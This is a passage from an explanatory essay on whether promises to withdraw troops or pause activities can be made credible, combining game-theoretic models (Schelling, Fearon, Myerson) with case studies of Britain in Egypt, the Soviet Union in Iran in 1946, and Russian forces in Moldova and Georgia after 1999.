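# Promises to withdraw or to pause: can they be enforced when the promiser controls compliance?

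## What makes a promise to leave or to stop believable

A promise to withdraw or to pause is a promise to leave a territory or stop an activity, often by a set date or once some condition holds. States make such promises about occupying armies and weapons tests, armed groups about their arsenals, and companies about products they may come to think dangerous. The promiser commands the troops or owns the machines involved, so it controls compliance and can delay, limit or reverse the promised act without anyone's permission. Since no court officer can force an army to leave, the other side has to judge, before it gives anything in return, whether the promiser will still want to keep its word when the time comes. A promise is a credible commitment if others have reason to believe it will hold at that moment.

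Much of the theory goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that a corporation benefits from the "right to be sued", which textbooks list among its legal privileges, because it gives the firm the power to make a promise. Nobody lends to a firm that creditors cannot take to court. Two parties need a promise whenever one of them takes a final action that the other cannot control and still has some incentive to cheat under the agreement. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. Both would gain, but they may search desperately for a way to bind the prisoner not to inform and fail to find one.

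### One promise, played once

A game with two players and two moves illustrates the difficulty. B moves first and either refuses or makes a concession, such as lifting an embargo, ending its attacks on a garrison or halting a programme of its own. If B refuses, nothing changes and each side scores 0. If B makes the concession, A, who controls compliance, keeps or breaks its promise. If A keeps it, each side scores 2. If A breaks it, A gets the concession and also keeps the territory or continues the activity, so A scores 12 and B scores −3.

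Backward induction, the standard way to solve such a game, starts at the last move and works back to the first. At the last move, A gets 12 by breaking the promise and 2 by keeping it, so A breaks it. B can foresee this, so B is choosing between −3 and 0, and refuses. Both get 0, though both would have preferred 2.

B can doubt A's promise without thinking A is lying. A may sincerely mean to keep the promise when making it, because it would bring the concession, but once A has the concession, the reason to keep the promise is gone. Economists call a promise time inconsistent if it is worth making now but won't be worth keeping later. The idea entered economic policy chiefly through Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In a stock example, which the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* also uses, a government announces that it will pay no flood relief because it wants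 to keep houses off a flood plain. Once people have built there and the river has flooded, paying relief is kinder. People who foresee this build there anyway.

Controlling compliance does not by itself lead a promiser to break a promise. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) models two sides bargaining under the threat of war, where the side that makes an offer can retract it after the other accepts. The freedom to retract does not lead to greater demands, and the proposer can do best by honouring the deal. In the game above, A breaks the promise because breaking it brings 12 and keeping it brings 2. If breaking it brought only 1, A would keep it without enforcement and B could safely go first.

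### The same promise over many periods

An army that has withdrawn can return, a paused programme can restart, and the two sides usually keep dealing with each other. So suppose the game repeats, and B concedes in every period until it catches A breaking its promise, after which it never concedes again.

Breaking the promise now gives A a one-off gain g, here 12 − 2 = 10. It also puts at risk the cooperation that is worth v = 2 to A in each later period. A values a later period less than the present one, by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so that a loss of 2 in the next period weighs 2δ today, the same loss one period further on weighs 2δ², and so forth. The whole stream adds up to δv/(1 − δ). B may fail to notice the breach, and if p is the chance that B catches it, A's expected loss is p times that sum. A therefore keeps the promise if

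pδv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

With δ = 0.9 and certain detection, A would lose 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18 by breaking the promise, which is more than the gain of 10, so A keeps it. If B has only a 50% chance of detecting the breach, the expected loss falls to 9 and A breaks the promise. A also breaks it if detection is certain but δ drops to 0.8, because the loss is then 1.6/0.2 = 8. At δ = 0.9, A keeps the promise only if the probability of detection, p, is above about 0.56. Even with certain detection, A keeps it only if δ is above about 0.83.

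δ measures more than patience. It also carries the chance that the relationship will last long enough for the penalty to bite. The political scientist James Fearon, in work that returns below, names the sort of events that shorten the future in this sense: Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, lists government instability, elections and random domestic pressure to renege. A cabinet that expects to fall in the spring has little to fear from what the other side will do in the autumn.

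Nobody can look up these quantities, and critics of the whole approach have made much of that. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), an essay in the journal *International Politics*, charges Schelling with misrepresenting Cuba and Vietnam, the encounters he used to illustrate his theory. It blames habits of microeconomics and of Cold War America that substituted technical fixes for political insight. The criticism partly applies to the inequality too. A revolution or a lost election can change g suddenly, and a government may not know its own v until it has lost it. The inequality is safest as a guide to whether a change in circumstances makes a breach more or less attractive.

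An army that does nothing stays where it is, so inaction breaks a promise to leave but keeps a promise to pause. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), make a corresponding distinction between deterrence, which can continue indefinitely, and compellence, the effort to make someone act, which needs a deadline because the other side can otherwise procrastinate until the question is moot. Promises to leave are therefore usually broken by deferral. A keeps affirming the promise but postpones leaving a few months at a time, and no single postponement seems serious enough to justify a rupture. Pauses more often fail by evasion, where A does the forbidden thing in secret or under a narrow reading of the words, or by breakout, where A suddenly or secretly returns to the activity to gain a lead.

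### Devices that change the sum

Each known remedy changes one term in the inequality or adds a new one. The table starts from the failing case above, with δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, where A expects to lose 9 and gain 10.

| Device | What it changes | Effect in the failing case |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, forfeits, hostages | Adds a loss that A suffers when caught | An extra loss of 4 lifts the expected loss to 11 |
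| Small stages | Divides g | With two stages of 5 each, 9 exceeds 5 |
| Reciprocity | Supplies v, and can raise it | v = 2.5 lifts the expected loss to 11.25 |
| Verification | Raises p | p = 0.6 lifts the expected loss to 10.8 |
| Third-party guarantor | Adds a loss that does not depend on B | A penalty of 8 that follows half of all detected breaches lifts the expected loss to 11 |
| Moving control to someone else | Takes the breach out of A's hands | A has no gain of 10 to weigh |

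Tying hands means arranging to lose something if one breaks a promise, or making the promise impossible to break. Schelling's example is a man who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller, who can see the bet, has to accept $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Such a commitment therefore holds only if whoever can release the promiser refuses to do so. A statute requiring withdrawal does little to bind a government whose own majority can quickly repeal it.

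Public opinion can hold a leader to a promise. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members over a wage claim of $2 until the officials cannot settle for less and keep their posts. Political scientists call the penalty that voters, members or customers impose on a leader who backs down an audience cost. Its size in practice is an empirical question. But the game theorist Roger Myerson argues that voters tend to care more about their country's resolve than about its restraint, and to think leaders weaker when they reassure an adversary (Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*). A promise to leave is a promise of restraint, so if he is right, the home audience may punish a leader for keeping it.

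A forfeit can make a promise believable even without an audience. Rulers once exchanged hostages, and a deposit with a neutral bank serves the same purpose, provided that the promiser cannot get it back after a breach.

Carrying out a promise in small stages reduces how much A can seize at any one time. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they each divide the million into many small contributions, neither risks more than one instalment, and each can stop as soon as the other does. Slantchev notes that the International Monetary Fund pays out large loans in tranches for the same reason.

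An agreement carried out in stages can unravel from its last stage, as Slantchev shows with a stylised exchange of land for security. Israel can hand over a piece of territory or stop the process, then the Palestinians can curb attacks or stop, and so on for five decisions. If every step is completed, each side gets 5. But at the last decision Israel gets 6 by keeping the remaining land and only 5 by giving it up, so it stops. The Palestinians foresee this and stop one step earlier, because that gives them 4 instead of 3. The same reasoning applies at every earlier decision, so the process never starts, and Israel gets 1 and the Palestinians 0. Slantchev calls this the extreme case. Real parties are unsure of each other's incentives and will probably take a few steps, but the temptation to stop first grows as the end approaches. Fearon adds that the unravelling is fragile in theory, since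 it can disappear if the two sides do not share a firm belief about which period is the last.

A promise to leave or to stop is believable only if the promiser still has something to lose after the last stage. In an example from Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), two players first play a game in which each scores 3 if both are friendly, but either can score 5 by turning on a friendly partner. They then play a second game in which each scores 5 if they are still on good terms and 2 if they are not. Turning on the partner gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the first game but loses 5 − 2 = 3 in the second, so both stay friendly. This works because keeping good terms in the second game benefits both players even without a further penalty. A withdrawing state that wants trade or a border treaty with the country it is leaving is in a similar position.

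Under reciprocity, each side's compliance depends on the other's, and the threat to stop complying determines the size of v. Fearon's example is satellite reconnaissance, where each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone because either could retaliate in kind. He also notes that reciprocity can fail after a civil war, because the faction that gains power may use it to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, leaving them unable to retaliate. Reciprocity needs a response window, a period in which the injured side has discovered the breach and can still respond usefully, and a side attempting breakout tries to eliminate that period.

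When B is too weak to punish anyone, an outsider has to impose the penalty. A third-party guarantor can promise to act if A breaks its promise, but then the guarantor's promise has to be credible, and it may itself be time inconsistent. The table accounts for this by assuming that the guarantor acts only half the time. A more drastic option is to take the decision away from A. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to agree not to use an island militarily may have to destroy its usefulness. Slantchev discusses delegating to an agent who is less tempted than the promiser, and warns that an opponent used to one-man rule may refuse to believe that any agent really constrains a leader. Custody by an outsider avoids that doubt only if the outsider can refuse A's demands and enforce the refusal.

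### Finding a breach and answering it

Verification, which means finding out whether a promise is being kept, affects only p in the inequality, and p is multiplied by v. If v is zero, because B has nothing left to withhold or would not withhold it, then A's expected loss is zero and A breaks the promise even if detection is certain. Ikle (1960), in the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He listed four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position it would have held without an agreement, and measures that go further. A third-party monitor who observes and reports brings on the first of these, but the others follow only if somebody else chooses to act.

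The speed of discovery counts as well as its likelihood. In the worked game, suppose that B always finds the breach, but some periods late. A's loss shrinks from 18 by a tenth for each period of delay. After five periods it is still 10.6 and A keeps the promise; after six it is 9.6 and A breaks it. Fearon builds this into a continuous version of the game, where a state keeps an agreement if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

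Here r is the rate at which the promising state discounts the future, Δ is the time the other side needs to detect and answer a breach, a is the gain per unit of time from cheating, c is the cost per unit of time once cooperation has collapsed, and z is what the state gets from the agreement. Because r and Δ appear only as a product, halving the time needed to detect and answer a breach helps as much as halving the discount rate. A lower z makes the promise harder to keep, so the side with worse terms needs closer monitoring.

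B must also want to act on what it finds, and it often will not. In the repeated game B loses its own 2 per period by ending cooperation, so after a breach it may well prefer to accept an apology. Schelling saw the same problem in threats. Once a threat has failed to deter, both parties have an interest in undoing it, and if the limits are vague, both will welcome the vagueness. His answer is to make the penalties small and frequent. A donor is unlikely to cut off all aid over some misuse of funds, and the recipient knows it. But a small reduction for each small misuse is believable, and after a few of them the recipient has learnt the lesson. Deferral proceeds by steps each too slight to justify ending cooperation, so graded penalties are probably the only ones B would impose against it.

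Inspection can itself depend on a promise that the inspectors will not spy. In the 1950s and early 1960s Soviet leaders refused American inspectors on their territory because they did not trust that promise. Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese" (quoted in Fearon).

### What a condition adds

Many promises bind only if something happens first, such as a promise that the army will leave when the country is stable, or that the programme will stop if the rival stops. A conditional promise like this also needs someone to judge whether the condition has been met.

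A is caught in a breach only if it is seen to stay and those whose opinion matters to A accept that the condition was met. Troops in a capital city are visible to everyone, so the probability that A is seen to stay is 1. If observers split evenly over whether the country is stable, the probability that they accept the condition was met is 0.5. Then p is again 0.5, the expected loss is again 9, and A stays. A disputable condition therefore lowers p for an open breach, as concealment does for a secret one. When A is itself the judge, p comes close to zero. Myerson writes that people may doubt a conditional promise because the promiser "could make false claims about conditions in the future" to justify whatever suits it.

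A condition also gives A a reason to hope that it stays unmet. Until it is met, A keeps the 10 it would lose by leaving and forfeits nothing, since it has broken no promise. A can keep the condition unmet by outright sabotage, but also by training the local army slowly, raising the standard as it comes within reach, or not trying very hard. B has the opposite incentive, to declare the condition met when it is not, so neither party is a good judge.

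Promisers still attach conditions because a condition can give the other side a reason to act. Myerson measures the deterrent value of a threat as the probability that the threatener will act if provoked, minus the probability that it will act anyway. The same subtraction applies to a promise. Suppose that A promises to leave if B disarms, that A's departure is worth 20 to B, and that B loses 5 by disarming. If B believes that A would leave with probability 0.9 after disarmament and 0.2 without it, disarming brings B an expected gain of 14, which outweighs the loss. If B puts the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.6, the expected gain is only 2, and B keeps its weapons. If A will leave on a fixed date whatever B does, the difference is zero. The two sides can then dispute only whether A has met the date, but B has no reason to disarm.

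A promise to stop is also harder to believe when the promiser keeps changing its demands. Myerson observes that adversaries who expect that accepting one demand will bring another may rationally prefer to fight at once. He thinks the strongest powers have the most trouble with this, because the strength that makes their threats believable also makes their restraint doubtful. This applies to promises to end an occupation, since the party making them is usually the stronger one.

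Schelling and Myerson disagree about how to word conditions. Writing about threats, Schelling wants to leave as little room as possible for judgment, and would tie the terms to overt acts even if that makes them somewhat arbitrary. His example is the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, which in 1950 announced larger allotments for countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones for the rest. It had fixed no base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the scheme "suffered from implausibility". Myerson argues that no finite number of words can mark the boundary exactly, and that a starkly worded condition invites the other side to satisfy its letter in some way as harmful as the conduct it was meant to prevent. He would state general principles and rely on outside observers to interpret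 them. The promiser should not control these observers, so that they can be expected to criticise it if it breaks its promise, and they should not be hostile to it, so that they will confirm when it has kept its promise.

A promise to withdraw can use both pieces of advice. The withdrawal itself can be defined as precisely as Schelling advises, for example as troops behind a line by a given date. Stability, good faith and an end to violence can't be defined that precisely, so a neutral judge serves better there than a longer definition. But the judge only gives an opinion, which affects the promiser only if it wants to be thought reliable. Myerson concedes that in a democracy the final judgment belongs to the domestic electorate, which may see the facts quite differently from the neutral observers.

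### A long future and a hard bargain

Raising δ makes every promise in the inequality easier to keep, but Fearon showed that it may not make cooperation more likely, contrary to what scholars of cooperation had long concluded. Before anyone can enforce an agreement, the parties have to choose one from many that differ in the date, the amount of territory, or the timing of payment. He models this choice as a war of attrition between two sides that prefer different deals, in which both are worse off without an agreement until one gives in. The more the parties care about the future, the more the better deal is worth over its lifetime and the less another month of waiting hurts, so both hold out longer.

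He gives a case in which the difference between the deals is 1 per year, each side loses 5 per year without an agreement, and both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and his formula gives an average wait of one year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same formula gives two years, and with 1 per cent it gives ten.

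The result depends on there being only two deals. If the parties can divide the stakes in any proportion and know each other's costs, they agree at once in standard models, however patient they are. If each is unsure of the other's costs, the models yield no single prediction, and some still include long stand-offs in which only delay can convincingly show toughness. Fearon also describes his evidence as rough. He notes that territorial disputes, whose settlement both sides expect to be permanent, often last for decades, while governments agree quickly on short-lived joint action such as support for a currency. This comparison suggests a trade-off between withdrawals and pauses. A final withdrawal behind a permanent border gives both sides the most reason to hold out for better terms, while a temporary pause is easier to agree on but gives the parties less future benefit to lose by breaking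 their word.

Deadlines for bargaining help only if the bargainers cannot move them. In the world trade talks that Fearon reviews, the deadlines negotiators set for themselves did little to draw out final offers. The decisive concessions of the Kennedy Round came in 1967, just before the negotiating authority that Congress had granted the American government was due to expire. Even such external deadlines failed in the later Uruguay Round, when the United States and the European Community let three of them pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

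Fearon argues that when both sides expect that no bargain could be enforced, neither has a reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to make enforcement possible, not talk at all, or commit to something vague for political purposes. This matters for any list of kept and broken promises, because a promise without a date, a measurable act or anyone to judge compliance may have been empty from the start, and both parties may have known it when they signed.

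## Promises to end an occupation: Egypt from 1882 and northern Iran in 1946

British troops landed in Egypt in 1882 and put down a revolt against the Khedive, the country's hereditary ruler under the Ottoman sultan. Britain promised to leave once order and the Khedive's authority were secure, but its last garrison did not leave until June 1956. In 1942 Britain and the Soviet Union, which had jointly occupied Iran, promised to leave within six months of the end of the war. Britain left on time, and the Soviet army left about two months late. Anyone could check whether the promise to Iran had been kept because it set a deadline, whereas Britain itself judged whether its condition for leaving Egypt had been met.

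### Egypt: a condition without a date

Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, gave the assurance in a circular to the other powers in January 1883, but set no date or test for withdrawal. The Spectator, following a report in The Times, noted that he had not expressed "any distinct view of the future". In March an editorial in The Lyttelton Times, a New Zealand newspaper, counted eight Egyptian problems in the circular and found a clear policy on only two, neither of them the withdrawal of troops. According to a telegram in the Manawatu Standard's *Affairs in Egypt* (1883), the French premier, Duclerc, told his parliament that France would keep its freedom of action because England had decided to act alone.

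Britain did begin to withdraw. Granville's despatch in The Gazette shows that on 1 November 1883 he approved advice from Sir Evelyn Baring, the British consul-general, to reduce the force and move the remaining 3,000 men to Alexandria. Later that month *The Crown Prince of Germany's Visit to Spain*, a column of cables in the Daily Telegraph (Napier), reported the plan beneath a headline about a "complete" rout of Egyptian troops. Rebels in Sudan had destroyed an Egyptian army, and Britain dropped the reduction.

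The danger in 1883 was real, so Britain could have made this first deferral in good faith. But a less sincere occupier could have used the same condition to stay, because nobody could show that Egypt would be orderly without the garrison while the garrison was there. The occupier could credit any quiet to the garrison and treat any disorder as a reason to keep it. It could also raise the standard. Lord Dufferin, whom London had sent to design a new Egyptian constitution, opposed withdrawal until the new government was working thoroughly, and only British officials were in a position to judge when that was.

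An 1885 agreement between Britain and the Ottoman government went some way towards letting both sides judge when Britain should withdraw. Each would send a commissioner to Egypt, and the two would report once they were satisfied that Egypt's frontiers were secure and its government stable. A favourable report would only have led the two governments to discuss a convention for withdrawal "within a convenient period", in the words of a summary in the Papers Past newspaper archive.

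The British commissioner, Sir Henry Drummond Wolff, returned with a firmer promise. *Nubar Pasha, Evelyn Baring and a Suppressed Article in the Drummond-Wolff Convention* (Cannon, 2009) dates the convention to 22 May 1887. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, explained its terms to the House of Lords on 10 June, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. Britain would withdraw three years after ratification unless there was then an external or internal danger, in which case the troops would stay until it had passed. They could later return if there was a danger of invasion, of internal disorder, or of Egypt failing to meet its international obligations.

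Lord Kimberley asked whether Britain would be the sole judge of the need to return. Salisbury replied that it would act "in full communication" with the Ottoman government but had refused to make Ottoman consent a precondition, because a danger might arise at any moment and grow during negotiations. This argument is reasonable, but it left the decision to Britain. The Spectator had reported in May that Britain could stay only two extra years if it expected disturbances, which would have meant leaving by about 1892. Salisbury mentioned no such limit, and by his account the withdrawal date was only the first time Britain would decide for itself whether to leave.

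The convention never took effect. According to Goldschmidt's *Drummond–Wolff Convention*, France and Russia objected, chiefly to the right of return, and their ambassadors persuaded the Sultan to withdraw his approval. Valkoun's *Britská zahraniční politika a Egypt v 80. letech 19. století*, a study of British policy in Egypt in the 1880s, attributes the failure to joint pressure and threats. The powers that most wanted Britain out had blocked the only dated promise to withdraw that it had offered. They could deny Britain a legal title but could not force its troops to leave. Salisbury had told the Lords that if the other powers withheld the necessary assent, Britain's engagements would lapse and "we remain in the same position as we were in before". Britain already held Egypt, so it lost nothing when the deal failed.

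Pressure at home was weak and went in both directions. In the Lords debate, the Earl of Carnarvon said he hoped that no diplomatic pressure would induce the government to give up any more of its claim to reoccupy. His view fits the audience Myerson describes, voters who value resolve above restraint. In August a member of the Commons moved to cut Baring's salary by £500 to protest at the failure to withdraw British administrators, explaining that this might be the only motion on which he could raise the subject (Hansard).

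France, the outside power best placed to hold Britain to its promise to leave, kept some leverage through the international commission that supervised Egypt's debt, where its representative could obstruct spending. France gave up that leverage in the Anglo-French agreement of April 1904, when it undertook not to ask for a time limit on the occupation in return for a free hand in Morocco. Egyptians had never been a party to Britain's promise.

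Britain declared a protectorate over Egypt in 1914. In 1922 it ended the protectorate and recognised Egypt as an "independent sovereign State" (declaration in *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt*, Qatar Digital Library), but it reserved the country's defence for later negotiation and its troops stayed. The treaty of 1936 confined them to the zone around the Suez Canal, with a peacetime limit of 10,000 soldiers. If, after twenty years, the two governments disagreed on whether Egypt could protect the canal alone, the Council of the League of Nations would decide. This was the first time that somebody other than Britain was to judge whether the condition for withdrawal had been met. But the League dissolved in 1946, ten years before the question could have reached it.

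Egyptians eventually made the canal base worth much less to Britain. Their government denounced the treaty in 1951, labourers walked out of the base, and armed groups attacked the garrison, which grew to several times the permitted size but needed most of its troops to guard the base. In the agreement of October 1954, Britain promised to leave within twenty months, with no condition about order in Egypt. For seven years it kept the right to use the base again if an outside power attacked Turkey or an Arab ally of Egypt. The last soldiers left in June 1956, a few days early.

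British troops returned to Egypt in November 1956, less than five months after they had left. Egypt had nationalised the canal company in July, and Israel had invaded Sinai at the end of October under a secret arrangement with Britain and France, which then landed forces, claiming to separate the combatants. American financial pressure and the arrival of a United Nations force led Britain and France to withdraw before the end of December. Britain had always been able to return, but doing so now brought an immediate penalty from the United States, which it could not risk defying.

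### Iran: who performed first

The Iranian promise had almost none of these loopholes. Article 5 of the 1942 treaty, which appears in draft in the Qatar Digital Library's *Persia. Anglo-Soviet-Persian Treaty of Alliance, 1942*, required Allied forces to leave within six months after an armistice or peace with Germany "and her Associates", whichever came first. The article defined associates broadly enough to include Japan, which surrendered on 2 September 1945. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that he had clearly understood the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, to accept 2 March 1946 as the deadline (Hansard (1946)).

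The Western powers withdrew from Iran first. In November 1945 Washington proposed that all foreign troops leave by 1 January. Moscow refused, but the Americans left anyway on 30 December, according to the US State Department's *November 19 to December 31, 1945*. The British left by the treaty date. Neither country then had troops in Iran whose withdrawal it could make conditional on a Soviet one. On 4 March 1946 Bevin told his colleagues that Moscow had announced it would keep troops in parts of Iran "pending the clarification of the situation there" (LSE's *Cabinet conclusions on the Soviet failure to withdraw from Iran* (1946)). The Soviet government was trying to replace a fixed date with a condition that it would judge itself, much as Britain had done in Egypt.

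The Soviet Union wanted oil, and it was protecting a friendly autonomous government that had taken power in Iranian Azerbaijan, in the north-west. The Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had already gone to Moscow to bargain. The Soviet minutes of his meeting with Stalin on 21 February, the UMD Digital Archive's *Reception of Prime Minister of Iran Qavam os-Saltaneh* (1946), show that Iranian law required the troops to leave before Iran could grant a concession. The Majlis, Iran's parliament, had made it a crime for a prime minister to discuss oil concessions while foreign troops were in the country, and had forbidden elections while they remained. The sitting Majlis was hostile and had twenty days left, so only a new one could approve a concession, and Iranians could not elect it until the troops left.

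The Majlis had in effect prevented Qavam from making concessions before the troops left, and he could truthfully say so. Stalin feared that the Shah would dismiss Qavam once the troops had gone, and said they would withdraw when Qavam's position was stronger. When pressed again, he said they would remain. He also cited a 1921 treaty as giving him a right to send troops. Qavam (1946), in *Aide Memoire, Presented to USSR NKID official P. B. Zudin*, answered that the treaty applied only if a third country used Iran to attack the Soviet Union, and that a Soviet envoy had confirmed this in writing in December 1921. He asked for a settlement on Azerbaijan and a timely withdrawal, and said he hoped an oil agreement would follow.

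Iran had first complained to the Security Council in January and appealed again in March. By then James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had privately told London that if Soviet troops stayed against Iran's wishes, the United States would have to go to the Council itself (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom*, 1946). The Soviet and Iranian governments reached a settlement in Tehran on 4 April. Murray (1946) reported to Washington in *The Ambassador in Iran (Murray) to the Secretary of State* that Soviet troops would leave unconditionally within five or six weeks. Within seven months, Iran would submit to the Majlis an agreement for a joint oil company, 51 per cent Soviet for its first 25 years and half Soviet for the next 25. The settlement treated Azerbaijan as an internal Iranian matter.

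Iran's delegate had told the Council that the Soviets would leave if the parties reached satisfactory agreements on other points. This infuriated the Soviet ambassador, Ivan Sadchikov, because he and Qavam had agreed to call the withdrawal unconditional and so keep the other subjects out of the debate. To satisfy the Council, Moscow said publicly that there were "no conditions", which weakened its position considerably by making it awkward to demand concessions later.

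The last Soviet troops had left Iran by about 8 May. While its army was there, the Soviet Union was A in the previous section's simple game, the side that moves last. By leaving before the Majlis had voted, it became B, and Iran was now the side with a promise still to keep.

Iran took advantage of this position in stages. Even before the evacuation finished, Mir Jafar Bagirov, the party chief of Soviet Azerbaijan, complained to Stalin that Qavam was delaying his promised talks with the Soviet-backed autonomous government in Iranian Azerbaijan while Iranian units advanced (Bagirov (1946), in *Letter from Bagirov to Stalin and Molotov about Qavam delaying talks*). In December the Iranian army retook the province. Qavam argued that he could not hold elections until the government controlled the whole country, and that without elections there would be no Majlis to vote on the oil concession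 Moscow wanted.

The seven months ran from 24 March. With three weeks left, Molotov reprimanded Sadchikov for offering Qavam an extension on his own initiative, in a message that Dekanozov forwarded to Stalin (Dekanozov 1946, *Dekanozov telegram to Stalin*). The archive's editors observe that Stalin had agreed to the exchange that let Iran escape. On 21 October 1947 one of Qavam's supporters proposed a company with a 49 per cent Soviet share in any oil that a new survey might find. The opposition refused because the motion also thanked Qavam (Allen 1947, *The Ambassador in Iran (Allen) to the Secretary of State*). The next day, a year late, Qavam put the agreement to the Majlis without recommending that it accept. By 102 votes to 2, the Majlis passed a text that declared the agreement void and offered the Soviet Union only talks about buying oil (Papers Past, *Persia Rejects Oil Agreement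 with Russians*).

Moscow accused Iran of having "treacherously violated its undertakings", in the wording of the Otago Daily Times' *Action by Persia* (1947). In *The Iranian Prime Minister (Qavam) to the Ambassador of the Soviet Union*, Qavam (1947) replied that the constitution made any such agreement contingent on the Majlis and that he had "in no way broken" his promise. Read literally, his promise was to submit a text, which he had done, though late. The Soviet government had taken it as a promise of oil. Moscow could have sent its army back, but it had already ruled out war over Azerbaijan in the spring of 1946, when Sadchikov told the province's leader, Jafar Pishevari, that war was the only remaining means of support and that Moscow could not accept it. Invading Iran again would have been much harder than keeping troops there had been.

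### What moved Moscow

President Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum. In 1980 Senator Henry Jackson went further, saying Truman had threatened to use the atomic bomb unless Soviet troops left Iran within 48 hours, and "they moved in 24 hours" (TIME's *Good Old Days*). *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis* (Thorpe, 1978) treats the ultimatum as a myth. George Kennan, who was in charge of the Moscow embassy at the time, remembered no such note, and the State Department's historians found no record of one. Thorpe estimates that Truman could not have sent it before 24 March.

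Stalin ordered the withdrawal that day, as Gasanly's *Iranian Azerbaijan* establishes from the order itself. The army had until some time between 30 April and 10 May to finish, which was slow for a government facing a nuclear deadline. Gasanly finds no documentary evidence of direct American military pressure at the decisive moment, and nothing in Soviet archives that establishes Stalin's reasons. Papers in Baku suggest to him that Stalin made his decision soon after the talks with Qavam failed in early March.

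Other historians give more weight to diplomacy. Azad (2025) credits American pressure through the Security Council together with the oil agreement. Both could have influenced Stalin, but only if he anticipated them, because the Council took up the crisis the day after he ordered the withdrawal and Qavam signed the oil letters eleven days after the order. The Council's later demand that the troops leave by 6 May, which Moscow's delegate called illegal, fell within a timetable Stalin had already set.

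In *Letter, I. V. Stalin to Cde. Pishevari*, Stalin (1946) explained the withdrawal to the ally he was abandoning. He wrote that the British and Americans were asking why, if Soviet troops could stay in Iran, British troops should not stay in Egypt, Syria, Indonesia and Greece. Gasanly dismisses this as a smokescreen for Soviet designs on oil and the Black Sea straits, and a letter meant to calm a betrayed ally is weak evidence of motive. But the drawback Stalin described was real, because every month Soviet troops stayed in Iran gave Britain another argument for delaying its own departure from Egypt. *Revisiting the Iranian Crisis of 1946* (Fawcett, 2014), which reviews the newer archival work, still lists the main actors' motives among the matters that historians need to explore further.

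## Russian troops in Moldova and Georgia after the 1999 Istanbul summit

At a summit in Istanbul in November 1999, Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to close bases in Georgia. Most of these promises had deadlines, as the wartime promise to Iran did. By the end of 2007 Russia had handed over three of its four main bases in Georgia. It removed its heavy weapons from Moldova on time, but as of December 2026 it still keeps soldiers and an ammunition depot there. NATO governments tried to enforce the promises by refusing to ratify an arms treaty that Russia wanted, but Russia eventually left the treaty without withdrawing the remaining troops.

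### The terms

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum of some 55 states that decides by consensus, hosted the summit. Thirty of those states also signed a revision of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Since 1990, the treaty had limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep on the continent. The Warsaw Pact no longer existed, so the revision gave each country its own limits.

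In the OSCE's *Istanbul Summit Declaration* (1999), the heads of state welcomed Russia's commitment to leave Moldova completely by the end of 2002. The OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999) contains the earlier deadline for removing heavy weapons from there and a joint statement in which Russia and Georgia set out terms for Russia's four bases in Georgia.

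| Promise | Date set in 1999 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moldova: remove or destroy weapons that the treaty limits | End of 2001 | Done on time |
| Moldova: withdraw all forces | End of 2002, later end of 2003 | Troops and ammunition remain |
| Georgia: cut to 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces | End of 2000 | Done on time |
| Georgia: close Vaziani, near Tbilisi | 1 July 2001 | Done on time |
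| Georgia: close Gudauta, in Abkhazia | 1 July 2001 | Russia claimed to have complied, but Georgia never received the base |
| Georgia: agree how long Batumi and Akhalkalaki would stay open | During 2000 | Agreed in 2005 and 2006, both closed in 2007 |

The withdrawal dates for Moldova came without conditions, which was new. In a 1994 agreement, Russia had promised to leave within three years but tied its departure to a settlement with Transnistria, the strip of Moldova east of the river Dniester where separatists had held power since a short war in 1992. The Russian parliament never ratified that agreement. A panel at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, saw the concrete deadline as a fundamental change from earlier expressions of goodwill, though it expected Russia to miss it.

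### Moldova: how a date acquired a condition

Within weeks of the summit, in January 2000, the Transnistrian leader, Igor Smirnov, refused to let an OSCE commission assess the weapons and ammunition due for removal. His troops also twice turned back Spanish inspectors who were entitled to visit under the treaty. The same month, the Russian foreign ministry reaffirmed its principle of "synchronization", which, as in 1994, tied withdrawal to a political settlement. These details come from the Jamestown Foundation, an American institute whose reporting is sharply critical of Moscow.

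Russia met the 2001 deadline for withdrawing heavy weapons from Moldova. But by the end of 2002, eight trainloads of arms and equipment had left and roughly 100 trainloads remained, according to the Arms Control Association's *An Extra Year for Russian Withdrawal from Moldova*. Machinery for destroying some of the more than 40,000 tons of ammunition had been at a local airport since the spring. Moscow said the separatists were blocking the trains and wanted compensation, including the cancellation of a $100 million gas debt.

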